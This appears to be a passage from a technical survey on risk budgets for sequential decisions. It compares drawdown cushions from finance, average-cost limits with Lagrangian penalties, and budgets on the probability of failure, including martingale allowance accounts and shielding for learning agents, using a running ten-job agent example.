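A fixed fraction is very restrictive because the investor has to prepare for the worst return at every step. With an account at its peak of 100, a 10% drawdown limit and a worst return of −20%, the fixed fraction permits a first investment of only 5.2 if there are ten steps, and 0.21 if there are 252. The cushion rule permits 50 in both cases because the investor can cut back after a loss.

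Hsieh proves that the best cushion policy never has a lower expected return than a fixed fraction that meets the same limit. A cushion policy can copy the fixed fraction's investments, since they are all safe, and at the last step also use the part of the cushion that the fixed fraction would leave idle. If the fixed fraction has a positive expected return and there are at least two steps, the best cushion policy has a strictly higher expected return.

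Hsieh also compared the two policies in simulations based on daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026 for a fund of large American companies and a fund of long-term US government bonds. The cushion policy had the higher estimated return over 21, 63 and 252 trading days at every drawdown limit tested, from 5% to 60%. But the fixed-fraction policy was a weak comparison because it had to survive its worst day 252 times in a row. The simulations also drew their returns from the same 2,910 days that defined the worst case, so no simulated daily loss could exceed it. They illustrate the benefit of reacting to losses but don't test what happens when the assumed worst case is wrong.

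### Losses between decisions

The original result is weaker for an investor who decides once a day, because they can't sell partway through a day's fall as a continuous trader can. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, prove that the strategy no longer guarantees the best long-run growth when the investor acts only at discrete times. Hsieh's safe investments are still multiples of the cushion, but the best multiple may change with the step and with z.

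Delay can also make the strategy unsafe. Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005) study *gap risk* in *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading*. This is the risk that the account falls through its floor because prices jump or the investor cannot trade in time. In the example, the investment of 25 is five times the cushion. The account can absorb a 20% fall in the investment between decisions, but a 25% fall would take the account to 88.75, below the floor.

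The amount an investor can safely hold therefore depends heavily on the assumed worst return. De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, use a model in which an asset can lose almost all its value in one step, so the investor can invest no more than the cushion, 5 instead of 25. The investor also cannot bet on falling prices, because a price can rise without limit.

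Some designers estimate the worst return from recent data. The trading agent in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the average return over a recent period and subtracts a multiple of the returns' standard deviation. After a calm period, this estimate allows large investments even though the data contain little information about crashes.

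### When the cushion reaches zero

An investor with no cushion cannot safely hold any risky assets. The account then earns at most interest, so it has little or no way to rebuild the cushion. A very small cushion has almost the same effect, so even an investor who never quite reaches the floor can get stuck just above it.

In *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) tested their policy on Tesla shares over 60 trading days in 2014, with a drawdown limit of 5%. The policy hit the limit, stopped investing and ended with a gain of 0.5%. A policy that aimed for the fastest growth, with no drawdown limit, gained 13.6% but had a drawdown of 22.5%.

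The effect was more costly in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (Hsieh, 2023), which tested the policy on a world share fund from January 2020 to September 2022. With a drawdown limit of 10%, the policy lost 8.4%. Holding the fund would have gained 10.6%, after a drawdown of 34% in the crash of early 2020. The policy stayed within its limit, but it had almost nothing invested when prices recovered. A version that reset the recorded drawdown to zero near the limit gained 21.0%, though the reset gave it a new drawdown allowance.

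These are only two stretches of price history, and the standstill would have looked wise if the market had kept falling. Simulations give a broader picture. *On Path–dependency of Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance strategies* (Carvalho, Gaspar and Sousa, 2018) examined strategies that invest three or five times the cushion and found that they can easily become "cash-locked", even when the asset ends the period worth much more than at the start. The danger grows with the multiple and the length of the period.

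### What carries over to an agent

Hsieh's test for a safe action can be applied to an agent with little change. It is then close to the minimal-budget rule of Castellano and colleagues, which rules out any action whose worst outcome would exceed the remaining budget. The budget then limits the size of each action as well as the total.

Engineers use a related rule to keep robots away from obstacles. If h is the safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires every action to satisfy

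h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Here γ is a single number that the designer chooses. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) explains that this kind of condition limits the fraction of the margin that the robot can lose in one step. With γ = 0.5, the robot can lose at most half its margin per step, like the investor who risks half the cushion each time. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies similar control to language models, but keeps the margin above a positive minimum instead of zero. The method requires influence over the margin, and the necessary correction can grow without bound as that influence fades.

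The ten-job agent cannot scale its risk like this, because it must do each job either safely or fast. Suppose it could do a fraction f of a job fast, for f extra points and a 10% chance of f units of damage. If it risked its whole remaining budget, which is at most one unit, on every job, it would average 16.5 points and 0.65 units of damage, the same as the best policy for whole jobs. If it risked half its remaining budget on every job, it would never run out, but it would average only 14.0 points, with 0.40 units of damage. Both policies stay within the hard limit and earn ten extra points per unit of expected damage.

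An owner who cares only about average points and the hard limit therefore gains nothing by holding back. Investors hold back because they dislike large swings in wealth, or because their gains and losses compound over many years. An agent's owner might have a different reason, such as wanting some budget left for an urgent job later. Scaling is also more useful when the agent can choose among many sizes of action, such as updating one server or a thousand, and learns of any damage before choosing the next batch.

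An agent's successes may not rebuild its cushion either. A trader's profits and losses are both in money, so a profit can offset a later loss. The points that the ten-job agent earns do not repair any damage. If they raised its cushion, earning points would allow the agent to do more harm. Otherwise, the cushion is just the remaining budget B, which only the owner can refill, perhaps at each new peak in performance. But a standstill may be less of a problem for an agent than for an investor, because the ten-job agent can still earn a point for every job it does safely after its budget is gone.

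The worst case is the hardest part of drawdown control to carry over to agents. An investor who buys shares for 25, without borrowing, can lose at most 25. An agent that runs a faulty command on a shared computer system may do damage far beyond the files the command was meant to change, and its designer may have no credible upper bound on that damage. Hsieh's test would then rule out the command whatever the budget.

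## The case for limiting risk on average

To limit average damage, an owner needs only an estimate of how much damage an action does on average, not knowledge of the worst it could do. The owner can often get this estimate from records of past runs. The owner of the ten-job agent would accept any policy whose damage averages no more than one unit per run.

The main argument for a limit on average risk is that an owner with many runs bears the total damage. If the agent does all ten jobs fast, the damage in a single run varies widely around its average of one unit, but over 1,000 independent runs, the average will fall between 0.94 and 1.06 units about 95% of the time. An owner can set money aside for a cost that steady, and the total is the same whether three accidents happen in one run or are spread across three.

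Another argument is that past damage shouldn't change later choices. After an accident on job three, the agent faces the same choice at job four as it did before. It can gain one more point by accepting a 10% chance of one more unit of damage. If that trade was worth making at job one, it is still worth making at job four.

Averages are also easy to work with. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that expected costs add up across the stages of a task, so a designer can estimate each stage's cost from its own sample mean. A designer cannot split a limit on a high percentile of the total cost by stage in this way unless the state includes the cost so far.

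### The ten jobs under an average limit

Each fast job adds one point and 0.1 units of expected damage. If average damage may be at most d units, the best possible reward is 10 + 10d points, up to 20. When d is 1, the agent can do all ten jobs fast and earn 20 points. It then has two or more accidents in 26.4% of runs.

The best policy under a hard limit of one unit earns 16.51 points, which is 3.49 fewer. After its first accident, that policy does every remaining job safely, which affects an average of 3.49 jobs per run. This avoids 0.349 units of damage, all from second and later accidents, so the owner gives up ten points for each unit avoided.

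Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much accidents harm the owner. The hard limit wastes reward if every accident does less than ten points of harm, and if every accident does more than ten, the agent should not do even the first job fast. The hard limit gives the best policy when the first accident does less than ten points of harm and each later one does more, perhaps because a client will forgive only one mistake.

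A slightly looser hard limit recovers most of the lost reward.

| Limit | Expected reward | Expected damage | Most damage possible in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of 1 | 16.51 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Hard limit of 2 | 19.15 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Hard limit of 3 | 19.85 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Average limit of 1 | 20 | 1 | 10 |

All four policies keep average damage to one unit or less. An owner who can accept two units of damage in a bad run loses only 0.85 points by capping damage at two units. The objection that hard limits waste reward is therefore much weaker when the owner can choose the cap, but the agent has to count its accidents to stay within any of the caps.

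### A fixed price on risk

The usual way to find the best policy under an average limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the limit with a price λ on each unit of safety cost. If R is the total reward of an episode, the agent maximizes

E(R) − λ × (E(C) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Since λ × d is the same for every policy, the agent can subtract λ times the safety cost from its reward at each step. Doing a job fast is then worth 1 − 0.1λ points more than doing it safely, so the agent should work fast if λ is below 10 and safely if λ is above 10. This comparison is the same at every job, so the policy needs no record of past damage and would not make the agent slow down after a fifth accident.

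The designer rarely knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy. After each batch of runs, it compares the average safety cost in the batch, Ĉ, with the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (Ĉ − d))

Here η controls the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned weight on safety cost that rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is more cautious than it needs to be. The algorithm improves the policy using the new weight, adjusts the weight again, and repeats until both settle.

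The price at which they settle is the *shadow price* of the budget, the amount by which the best achievable reward would rise with one more unit of budget. In the ten-job example, it is ten points per unit while d is below 1. Above that it is zero, because the agent already does every job fast.

Sometimes the penalty λ does not settle. If the owner lowers the average limit to 0.5, the best policy does half the jobs fast, and the right λ is exactly 10, where the agent is indifferent between fast and safe. The agent does every job fast at 9.99, causing twice the permitted damage, and every job safely at 10.01, using none of its budget. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ will swing between these two policies, so the designer has to add randomness, such as a coin toss before each job.

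Similar swings occur in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that Lagrangian methods converge to policies that meet the limit, but that the policies they try along the way often break it. The basic rule sets the penalty weight from the accumulated excess, and the paper uses a method from engineering control to make the weight also respond to the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that Lagrangian methods may be unsuitable for an agent that learns on real equipment, because the penalty weight at any given moment in training may produce an unsafe policy.

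A designer also can't carry a fixed penalty for risk over from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks to find the highest one at which the agent still earned more than 75% of the reward it earned with no penalty. That highest penalty was 1 in one navigation task and 30 in another.

### Why these methods now often track spending

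Although a policy under an average limit needs no memory in theory, many recent methods keep a running account anyway.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argue that the remaining budget is often crucial even when the limit is an average. They describe a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Each route stays within budget, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed the budget, so it needs to know which route it arrived by. Strictly, this example supports tracking the remaining budget when the limit applies to each run. A robot that switched at random would exceed the budget on some runs and stay under it on others, and its average could still meet the limit.

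There is better evidence that tracking the remaining budget makes learning easier. Sootla and colleagues ran a standard Lagrangian algorithm with and without the remaining budget in the state, on a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright. With it, the average cost almost never went over the limit. Without it, the algorithm had trouble converging under the same settings, although they acknowledge that tuning might have helped. They attribute the difference to how rare damage is in such tasks. An algorithm that doesn't track the budget detects an overrun only after the run has ended, while the remaining budget shows throughout how close the agent is to the limit.

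The same paper proposes varying the budget during training. An untrained agent tends to cause a burst of damage, and Sootla and colleagues noticed that the burst was usually smaller when the budget was smaller. Their method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the real one, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. In one version, a controller adjusts the budget after each round of training by

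K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of recent values of e), where e = scheduled budget − observed cost

The designer chooses the constants K₁ and K₂. The budget rises when costs are below schedule and falls when they are above it. Another version learns by trial and error when to raise, hold or lower the budget.

On the pendulum task with a hard limit, neither version prevented an initial burst of runs over budget, but both reduced the number afterward. Under an average limit, putting the balance in the state worked so well on simple tasks that the controllers seemed unnecessary. On harder robot tasks, an algorithm with a fixed schedule earned about as much reward as it did without one and generally caused less damage during training. With the schedule, the agent needs more training because it learns a series of policies instead of one.

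Brahmanage and Kumar enforce an average limit without learning a price, by ruling out actions that their luck-adjusted balance cannot cover. Without discounting, the balance changes after each action to

B′ = V(s′) + B − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the lowest expected cost of taking action a and then acting as safely as possible, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the resulting situation. If bad luck raises V(s′), the balance rises too, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if any policy can meet the average limit, every policy that obeys the rule does. The rule may also exclude some policies that would meet the limit.

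In the ten-job example, the safest policy carries no risk of an accident, so V is always 0, and Q is 0.1 for a fast job. As in a probability account, the balance falls by 0.1 with each fast job, so an accident does not stop the agent. Ten fast jobs use up the budget exactly and earn 20 points.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 simulated tasks. It kept average risk within budget on all 38, and on 16 it earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within budget. Its average use of the budget ranged from 57% to 81% across the three groups of tasks, which suggests that the rule is somewhat overcautious. They also trained it on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The trained policy came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of the test scenarios, compared with 30% for human captains, and reached its destination 88% of the time. A rival method had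 close encounters in 11% of the scenarios but never reached its destination.

The capped penalty that Yu and colleagues use for agents that work indefinitely combines the price and the account. Whenever the accumulated violation x changes, the agent loses or regains reward according to a function known as a Huber potential:

Φ(x) = 0 if x ≤ 0; Λx² / (2W) if 0 < x ≤ W; Λ(x − W/2) if x > W

The slope of Φ is the rate at which the penalty grows with further violation. It is zero while the agent is within its limit, rises steadily as the total violation grows, and stays at Λ once the total passes W. If Λ = 10 and W = 100, one more unit of violation adds about 5 points to the penalty when the total is 50, and 10 points when it is above 100.

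A learned multiplier changes the reward function every time it moves, which makes it harder to prove how quickly the agent learns. The Huber potential avoids this because the function stays fixed and only the agent's position on it changes. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's *regret* and its total violation both grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. Regret is the reward the algorithm loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit. In a small simulated problem of 32,000 steps, the algorithm had less regret and less violation than a recent method with a learned multiplier.

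Averages cause a further problem when the budget differs between tasks. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, point out that if one limit applies to all the budgets together, a policy can exceed tight budgets and offset this by staying well under generous ones. They train language-model agents to stay within budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps, and tell each agent its remaining budget at every turn. Two of their reward schemes learn a separate penalty weight for each budget size. These budgets limit resources instead of harm, but an owner who set different damage limits for different clients would face the same problem.

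### When the plan looks wrong halfway through

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy *time consistent* if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given what has happened so far. The best policy under an average limit may not be time consistent. Haviv showed this in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chong, Miller and Adaska work through the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

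In one example, an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. It has a 50% chance of being sent to a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it can choose between a region where it earns $10 a step and one where it earns $20 a step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. Choosing the $20 region would bring the overall average to 15%, so the agent has to choose the $10 region. But by the time it makes this choice, it has already avoided the first region, and 10% is within the limit. If it had started from that point, it would have chosen the $20 region.

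The inconsistency can also make a plan too lenient. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to limit the average share of time they spend broke and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If the chance is below one in eleven, the best plan after a win is to squander the money, because winning is so unlikely that going broke afterwards barely affects the average.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must cross a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause 10 units of damage. Tunnel B is clear. Damage may average at most 5 units. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8 units, but under the best plan the rover enters anyway. The plan stays within the limit because the expected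 damage is only 2 units when the sensor reports no rocks, and the two cases average 5. Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction".

Planning again after the sensor reading does not solve the problem. In a simplified version of the cave, the original plan earns 12 points and a plan that avoids tunnel A from the start earns 10. A rover that started with the original plan and revised it along the way averaged only 6.12 in tests.

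Chong and colleagues partly defend limiting risk on average. They show that the original plan remains optimal later if the limit changes to reflect what the plan does in other branches. In Haviv's example, the limit at the agent's choice becomes 5% instead of 12.5%. The penalty on bad states stays the same, so an owner who assigns a fixed penalty to damage has no reason to change the plan. The conflict arises when the owner applies the original limit again partway through, as people tend to do when they watch a rover drive towards rocks.

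Haviv proposed a limit that holds on every path, but no policy in the example can meet it, because the first region breaks the limit half the time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to the results of decisions that the agent controls. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) replaces the fixed limit with a "risk-to-go" that changes as events unfold, and uses it to solve Haviv's example. *On Dynamic Programming Principle for Stochastic Control under Expectation Constraints* (Chow, Yu and Zhou, 2018) also lets the limit vary with events, for problems in continuous time, because a fixed limit does not allow step-by-step planning.

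Ho and colleagues require the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost to stay within the original limit at every point. On six test problems, their planner always met this requirement, while a standard planner for average limits broke it in 36% to 75% of trials. The standard planner was not designed to meet it, so these figures show how often the two kinds of limit conflict. The stricter rule reduced reward slightly on one problem (from 11.98 to 11.77) and much more on another (from 10.78 to 6.61).

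The effect of this rule on the ten-job agent depends on what counts as cost so far. If the agent counts actual accidents, the first one uses up the whole limit, so expected future damage has to be zero after that, and the best policy is again the one that earns 16.51 points. If it counts 0.1 for each fast job, it is allowed to do all ten fast.

### When an average is safe to use

An average limit is easiest to defend when there are many runs, accidents on different runs are independent, and the owner can absorb any single loss. The case for it also depends on who is harmed. A company that breaks its own test servers can make up for a bad run with good ones, but a customer who loses their data gains nothing from the runs in which other customers kept theirs.

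Runs can be less independent than they seem when they are copies of one agent. Suppose a shared fault appears on one day in ten and makes every fast job on that day fail. Each fast job still has a 10% chance of an accident, and average damage is still one unit per run. But an owner with 1,000 runs a day now has nine days without damage for every day with 10,000 units of it, and adding more runs does not even out the damage across days.

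Rare disasters cause a different problem, because none may occur while an algorithm is learning its risk penalty from observed damage. Suppose each run has a one in 10,000 chance of doing 20,000 units of damage. The average damage is two units per run, twice the limit. But a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of producing no damage. The measured average is then zero, and the Lagrangian rule lowers the risk penalty when it should raise it. A probability account avoids this problem if its estimates are sound.

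## The case for budgeting the probability of failure

A limit on the probability of failure suits disasters that are too rare to show up in a damage account and too serious to average out. *Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a contract that gives an AI a total allowance of five in a trillion for the probability of destroying the world. Before each action, or group of correlated actions, the AI estimates the probability that the action will destroy the world and subtracts it from the allowance. The AI must do everything in its power to keep the balance from falling below zero.

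The contract extends to other agents. People and AIs could trade their allowances, much as companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. Before an agent hands over part of its allowance, it deducts the probability that the recipient will break the contract, counting a breach as equal to the end of the world. An AI that creates another AI must give it an allowance on the same terms. The proposer worked out how much safety work this would take in a long chain of AIs, each giving its successor the same fraction of its own allowance. If one unit of safety work halves the risk that the next AI goes wrong, each AI needs a fixed amount more work than the one before, so the total work grows with the square of the chain's length.

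A critic in the comments objected that "the budget replenishes". Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but if they are alive on Saturday, that risk has used up none of their budget. The critic also objected to subtraction. A player who pulls the trigger seven times in Russian roulette, spinning the six chambers before each pull, would use up 7/6 of a full budget, but the true chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^7, or about 72%. Subtraction deducts the full 1/6 for each later pull, although the player reaches it only by surviving the earlier ones. The total deducted also depends on whether one counts the pulls as seven events or as one.

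The proposer answered that surviving a risk restores none of the budget, because each deduction measures the share of all possible futures that an action has spoiled. The proposer accepted that adding the risks involves double counting but called the error negligible for small probabilities, which is correct. When separate risks add up to S, the sum overstates the true total by at most S²/2. For an allowance of five in a trillion, that is about one part in 400 billion of the allowance.

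When many agents act separately, each may find a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster worth taking for a large private gain. A thousand independent risks of that size add up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This is a reason to give each agent a risk budget, rather than have it only weigh downsides against benefits, as the critic proposed.

### What surviving a risk does to the allowance

Let Δ be the probability of failure that the owner allows for the whole run, r the risk of the next step, and x the allowance for the rest of the run if the agent survives that step. The agent either fails now, with probability r, or survives and fails later, with probability (1 − r) × x. Setting the total equal to Δ gives

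x = (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

If the owner of the ten-job agent allows a 20% chance of any accident, the allowance after one fast job without an accident is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 11.1%. Simple subtraction would give 10%, and resetting the allowance would give 20%.

Averaging the chance of failure over all runs confirms the figure. One run in ten has already failed, so its chance of failure is 1, and each of the other nine still has an 11.1% chance of failing. The average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2, as the owner intended. Allowing the surviving runs a 10% chance instead would give an average of 19%, leaving part of the allowance unused, and allowing them 20% would give 28%, which exceeds it.

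The critic was therefore right about double counting, and the proposer was right that surviving a job does not restore the risk it used up. A second fast job lowers the allowance to 1.2%, which is too little for a third. Together, the two fast jobs carry a 19% chance of an accident. If the owner restored the full 20% after every job without an accident, the agent could do all ten jobs fast and would have an accident in 65% of runs.

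An agent can also track its remaining allowance exactly by subtraction if it works in logarithms, because chances of survival multiply. An allowance of Δ becomes −ln(1 − Δ), which is 0.223 for 20%, and each fast job uses −ln(0.9), or 0.105. On this scale, seven pulls in Russian roulette use 1.28 whether the player counts them as one event or seven.

### The ten jobs under a 20% limit

A limit on the chance of any accident no longer constrains the agent after the first accident, so the best policy depends on what the agent may do afterward.

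| After the first accident | When the agent should work fast | Expected reward | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works safely | On any two jobs | 12.00 | 0.20 |
| The run ends | On the last two jobs | 11.88 | 0.20 |
| The agent may work fast | On the first two jobs, and on every job after an accident | 13.69 | 0.37 |

In each case, the agent also does one more job fast with a probability of 12%, which uses up the last of the allowance.

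If an accident ends the run, the agent should leave its risks until late, when it has few points left to lose. If the run continues after an accident and the limit no longer applies, the agent does better to have the accident early, which the owner doesn't want. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) avoids this problem by treating any failure as the end of the mission. An owner whose agent carries on after an accident needs another limit for the rest of the run.

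All three policies earn much less than the 16.51 points available under a hard limit of one unit of damage. But the policy that earns 16.51 points has an accident in 65% of runs, so a limit on damage and a limit on the probability of failure protect against different things.

A probability limit also works when even a job done safely has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, in which case the agent can't guarantee that it will stay within a hard limit of one unit. Ten such jobs together have a 1% chance of any accident, so a 20% limit leaves room for the agent to do some jobs fast. If it does two fast and eight safely, the chance of an accident is 19.6%.

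### Execution risk

Planners use the term *execution risk* for the probability that an agent will fail at some point in the rest of its run, given what has happened so far and the policy it is following. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, calculate it by working backwards:

ER(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) × (sum over next states s′ of T(s, a, s′) × ER(s′))

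Here r(s) is the chance of failing in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The policy meets the limit if the execution risk at the start is at most Δ. For two fast jobs, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Solving the same equation for the risk that remains after survival gives the update for the allowance.

Another way to get an exact total is to count only the first failure. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds markers to the state that show whether the system has already failed and whether the current failure is the first. A run can have only one first failure, so the probabilities of a first failure at each step can be added without double counting. With two fast jobs, these probabilities are 10% and 9%, for a total of 19%.

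This turns a limit on the probability of failure into a limit on the average number of first failures. Methods for average limits then apply, including adjustable penalties on risk. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) used such a penalty to steer a simulated vehicle around a picking zone where it might hit something. As the permitted chance of contact fell from 30% to 2%, the actual rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1% and the cost of the journey rose from 22.41 to 33.99. At the budgets in between, the average stayed within the limit, but individual trials could exceed it because the penalty kept oscillating.

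Planning under a probability limit is still hard, because the risk an agent can take in one future depends on what it would do in all the others. Ayton and Williams simplify the problem by testing each possible history separately. If every history that a policy can produce passes the test, the policy is sure to meet the limit. The test excludes some good policies, and on smaller problems the resulting plans averaged a few percent less reward than the best possible plans. But the planner ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state, and it handled a problem with about 35 trillion states in three minutes.

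Their limit can also rise with the expected reward. They give the example of an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low fixed limit, the vehicle would stay far from obstacles even when the best samples were near them, and with a high one, it would go close for samples worth only slightly more. They therefore let the mission designer permit more risk for a more rewarding plan, with each further gain in reward raising the limit by less.

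Some owners may accept a little damage but want a low chance of exceeding a set amount. The agent then needs to know both how much damage it has done and how much of the allowed probability of exceeding that amount remains. Alyassi and Khonji include the accumulated cost in the state and round it, as McMahan and Zhu do. The resulting plan keeps the probability of exceeding a cost threshold within its limit, but that threshold may be higher than the original by a small factor, 1 + ε.

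### Dividing the allowance among steps

Many planners avoid these calculations by using *risk allocation*, which gives each step a share of the allowance, with the shares adding up to no more than Δ. It relies on the union bound, or Boole's inequality, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the steps' separate chances of failure.

The union bound overestimates the risk because it counts a run with two failures twice. For two fast jobs it gives 20% instead of 19%, and the gap widens as the risks grow. An owner who allowed a 65.2% chance of an accident could let the agent do all ten jobs fast, but a planner using the union bound would allow only six. Alyassi and Khonji make a similar objection to two other standard bounds, Markov's and Hoeffding's inequalities, which keep a policy safe but reduce its reward.

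How the planner divides the allowance can matter even more. Dividing 20% equally among ten jobs gives each job 2%, which is not enough to do any job fast, so the agent earns only 10 points. Giving 10% to each of two jobs and nothing to the rest lets the agent do those two fast. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) divides part of its risk equally and states that a division tailored to the problem would be less cautious. An equal division keeps the calculation simple because the planner doesn't have to choose a separate share for every step.

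Any division made in advance also can't be adjusted to what the agent learns along the way. Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, describe a robot that random disturbances push into an area surrounded by obstacles. The planner should then require more careful steering, and should loosen that requirement if the robot drifts into open space.

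### Dividing the allowance among futures

An agent can do better by choosing its allowance for each situation that might arise. Suppose the ten-job agent has 10% left after job five and is about to learn whether the remaining jobs are urgent, with a 50% chance that they are. Fast work on an urgent job earns three extra points instead of one. If the agent works safely after any accident, a 10% allowance lets it do one fast job on average, and a 20% allowance lets it do two.

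If the agent accepts a 10% chance of an accident whether or not the jobs are urgent, it gains an average of two extra points. If it accepts a 20% chance when the jobs are urgent and none when they are not, it gains an average of three, and its overall chance of an accident is still 10%.

The allowance may therefore rise or fall with events, provided that its average over the possible next situations equals its present value. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. Huynh and colleagues use one to convert a limit on the probability of failure into a condition on every run. They study systems that move continuously under random noise, written w(t), and their Lemma 1 concerns an account q(t) that records the allowance. A policy keeps the probability of failure to at most η if and only if an account exists for which

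1. q(0) = η, and q changes only by dq(t) = c(t)ᵀ dw(t), which makes it a martingale;
2. q(t) always lies between 0 and 1;
3. at the end of the run, q is at least 1 if the run has failed and at least 0 if it has not.

The last two conditions must hold with probability one. The function c(t) is a second control, alongside the steering. It determines how the allowance changes in response to each random disturbance, and therefore how the agent divides its allowance among possible futures.

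They prove that such an account is enough by comparing its average value at the end of the run with the probability of failure. The account is at least 1 on every failed run and never negative on the others, so its average is at least the probability of failure. Since the account is a martingale, that average is still η, so the probability of failure is at most η.

For the other direction, they start with a policy whose true probability of failure, η₀, is within the limit η. At each moment, they take the probability that the run will fail, given its history so far. This probability is a martingale that starts at η₀ and ends at 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the unused allowance, η − η₀, gives the account, which they freeze if it reaches 1. The account then satisfies all three conditions, and the martingale representation theorem gives c(t).

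The ten-job agent's account moves in the same way, but in jumps. It starts at 20% and goes to 100% if the first fast job causes an accident, or to 11.1% if it does not. An accident is allowed only if the agent had enough allowance beforehand to cover it. The account turns a limit on an average into an almost-sure constraint, which the agent can respect one step at a time, as it would a hard limit on damage.

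Such an account also removes the inconsistency in Haviv's example. It assigns 20% to the region where the agent has no choices and 5% to the alternative, so the agent already has the adjusted 5% limit when it chooses.

The account's floor is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from the present situation. At the floor, the agent has to follow a safest policy. Above a higher level, the limit makes no difference because the account covers the risk of the policy the agent would choose without a limit. For the ten jobs, the floor is zero and the higher level is 65% at the start. Huynh and colleagues estimate both levels by sampling situations at random, and use them to plan robots' movements among obstacles.

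### The origins in finance

The lemma comes from work in mathematical finance on *stochastic target problems*, in which an investor must meet a target with probability one, such as having enough money to pay a claim whatever the market does. Bouveret and Picarelli's *A level-set approach for stochastic optimal control problems under controlled-loss constraints* (2018) extends the conversion to limits on average loss at several dates. It uses a separate account for each date, so the number of accounts falls as the dates pass.

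Bouchard, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control with Expectation Constraint in a Smooth Boundary Case*, examine what happens when the account reaches the floor. Their limit can apply to any average loss, and the floor is then the lowest average loss still achievable. On average, under any policy, the account stays level during the run and the floor stays level or rises. If the two meet and the account may never drop below the floor, they must move together until the end. An agent that has used all its spare allowance is then like an investor with no cushion. Good luck may reduce the risk ahead, but the account falls by the same amount, so the agent never regains the freedom to choose.

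Earlier methods for constrained control often assume that the system can move back inside its boundary. Bouchard and colleagues point out that this assumption fails here, which undermined a theorem in a 2010 paper that Bouchard co-wrote. The account can also move arbitrarily fast, so they limit its speed, solve the easier problem, and prove that its solution approaches the true one as they raise the limit. The proof requires enough randomness in every direction to make the floor smooth, but adding a little artificial noise extends it to other cases. So far they have used neural networks to solve a simple model of a life insurer's investments.

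### Agents that choose their own allowances

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same principle to agents that learn by trial and error in separate steps. The state includes an allowance q. When the agent picks an action a, it also picks the allowance q(s′) that it will have in each possible next state s′. A *shield*, a layer of software that restricts the agent's choices, enforces two rules:

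sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

P is the probability of each next state, and β is a slightly cautious estimate of the lowest achievable probability of failure from that state. Since β is 1 in an unsafe state, the agent cannot understate the risk of a failure by giving it a small allowance. Sauté's balance, by contrast, falls by whatever cost occurs, and the agent cannot choose how it varies between futures.

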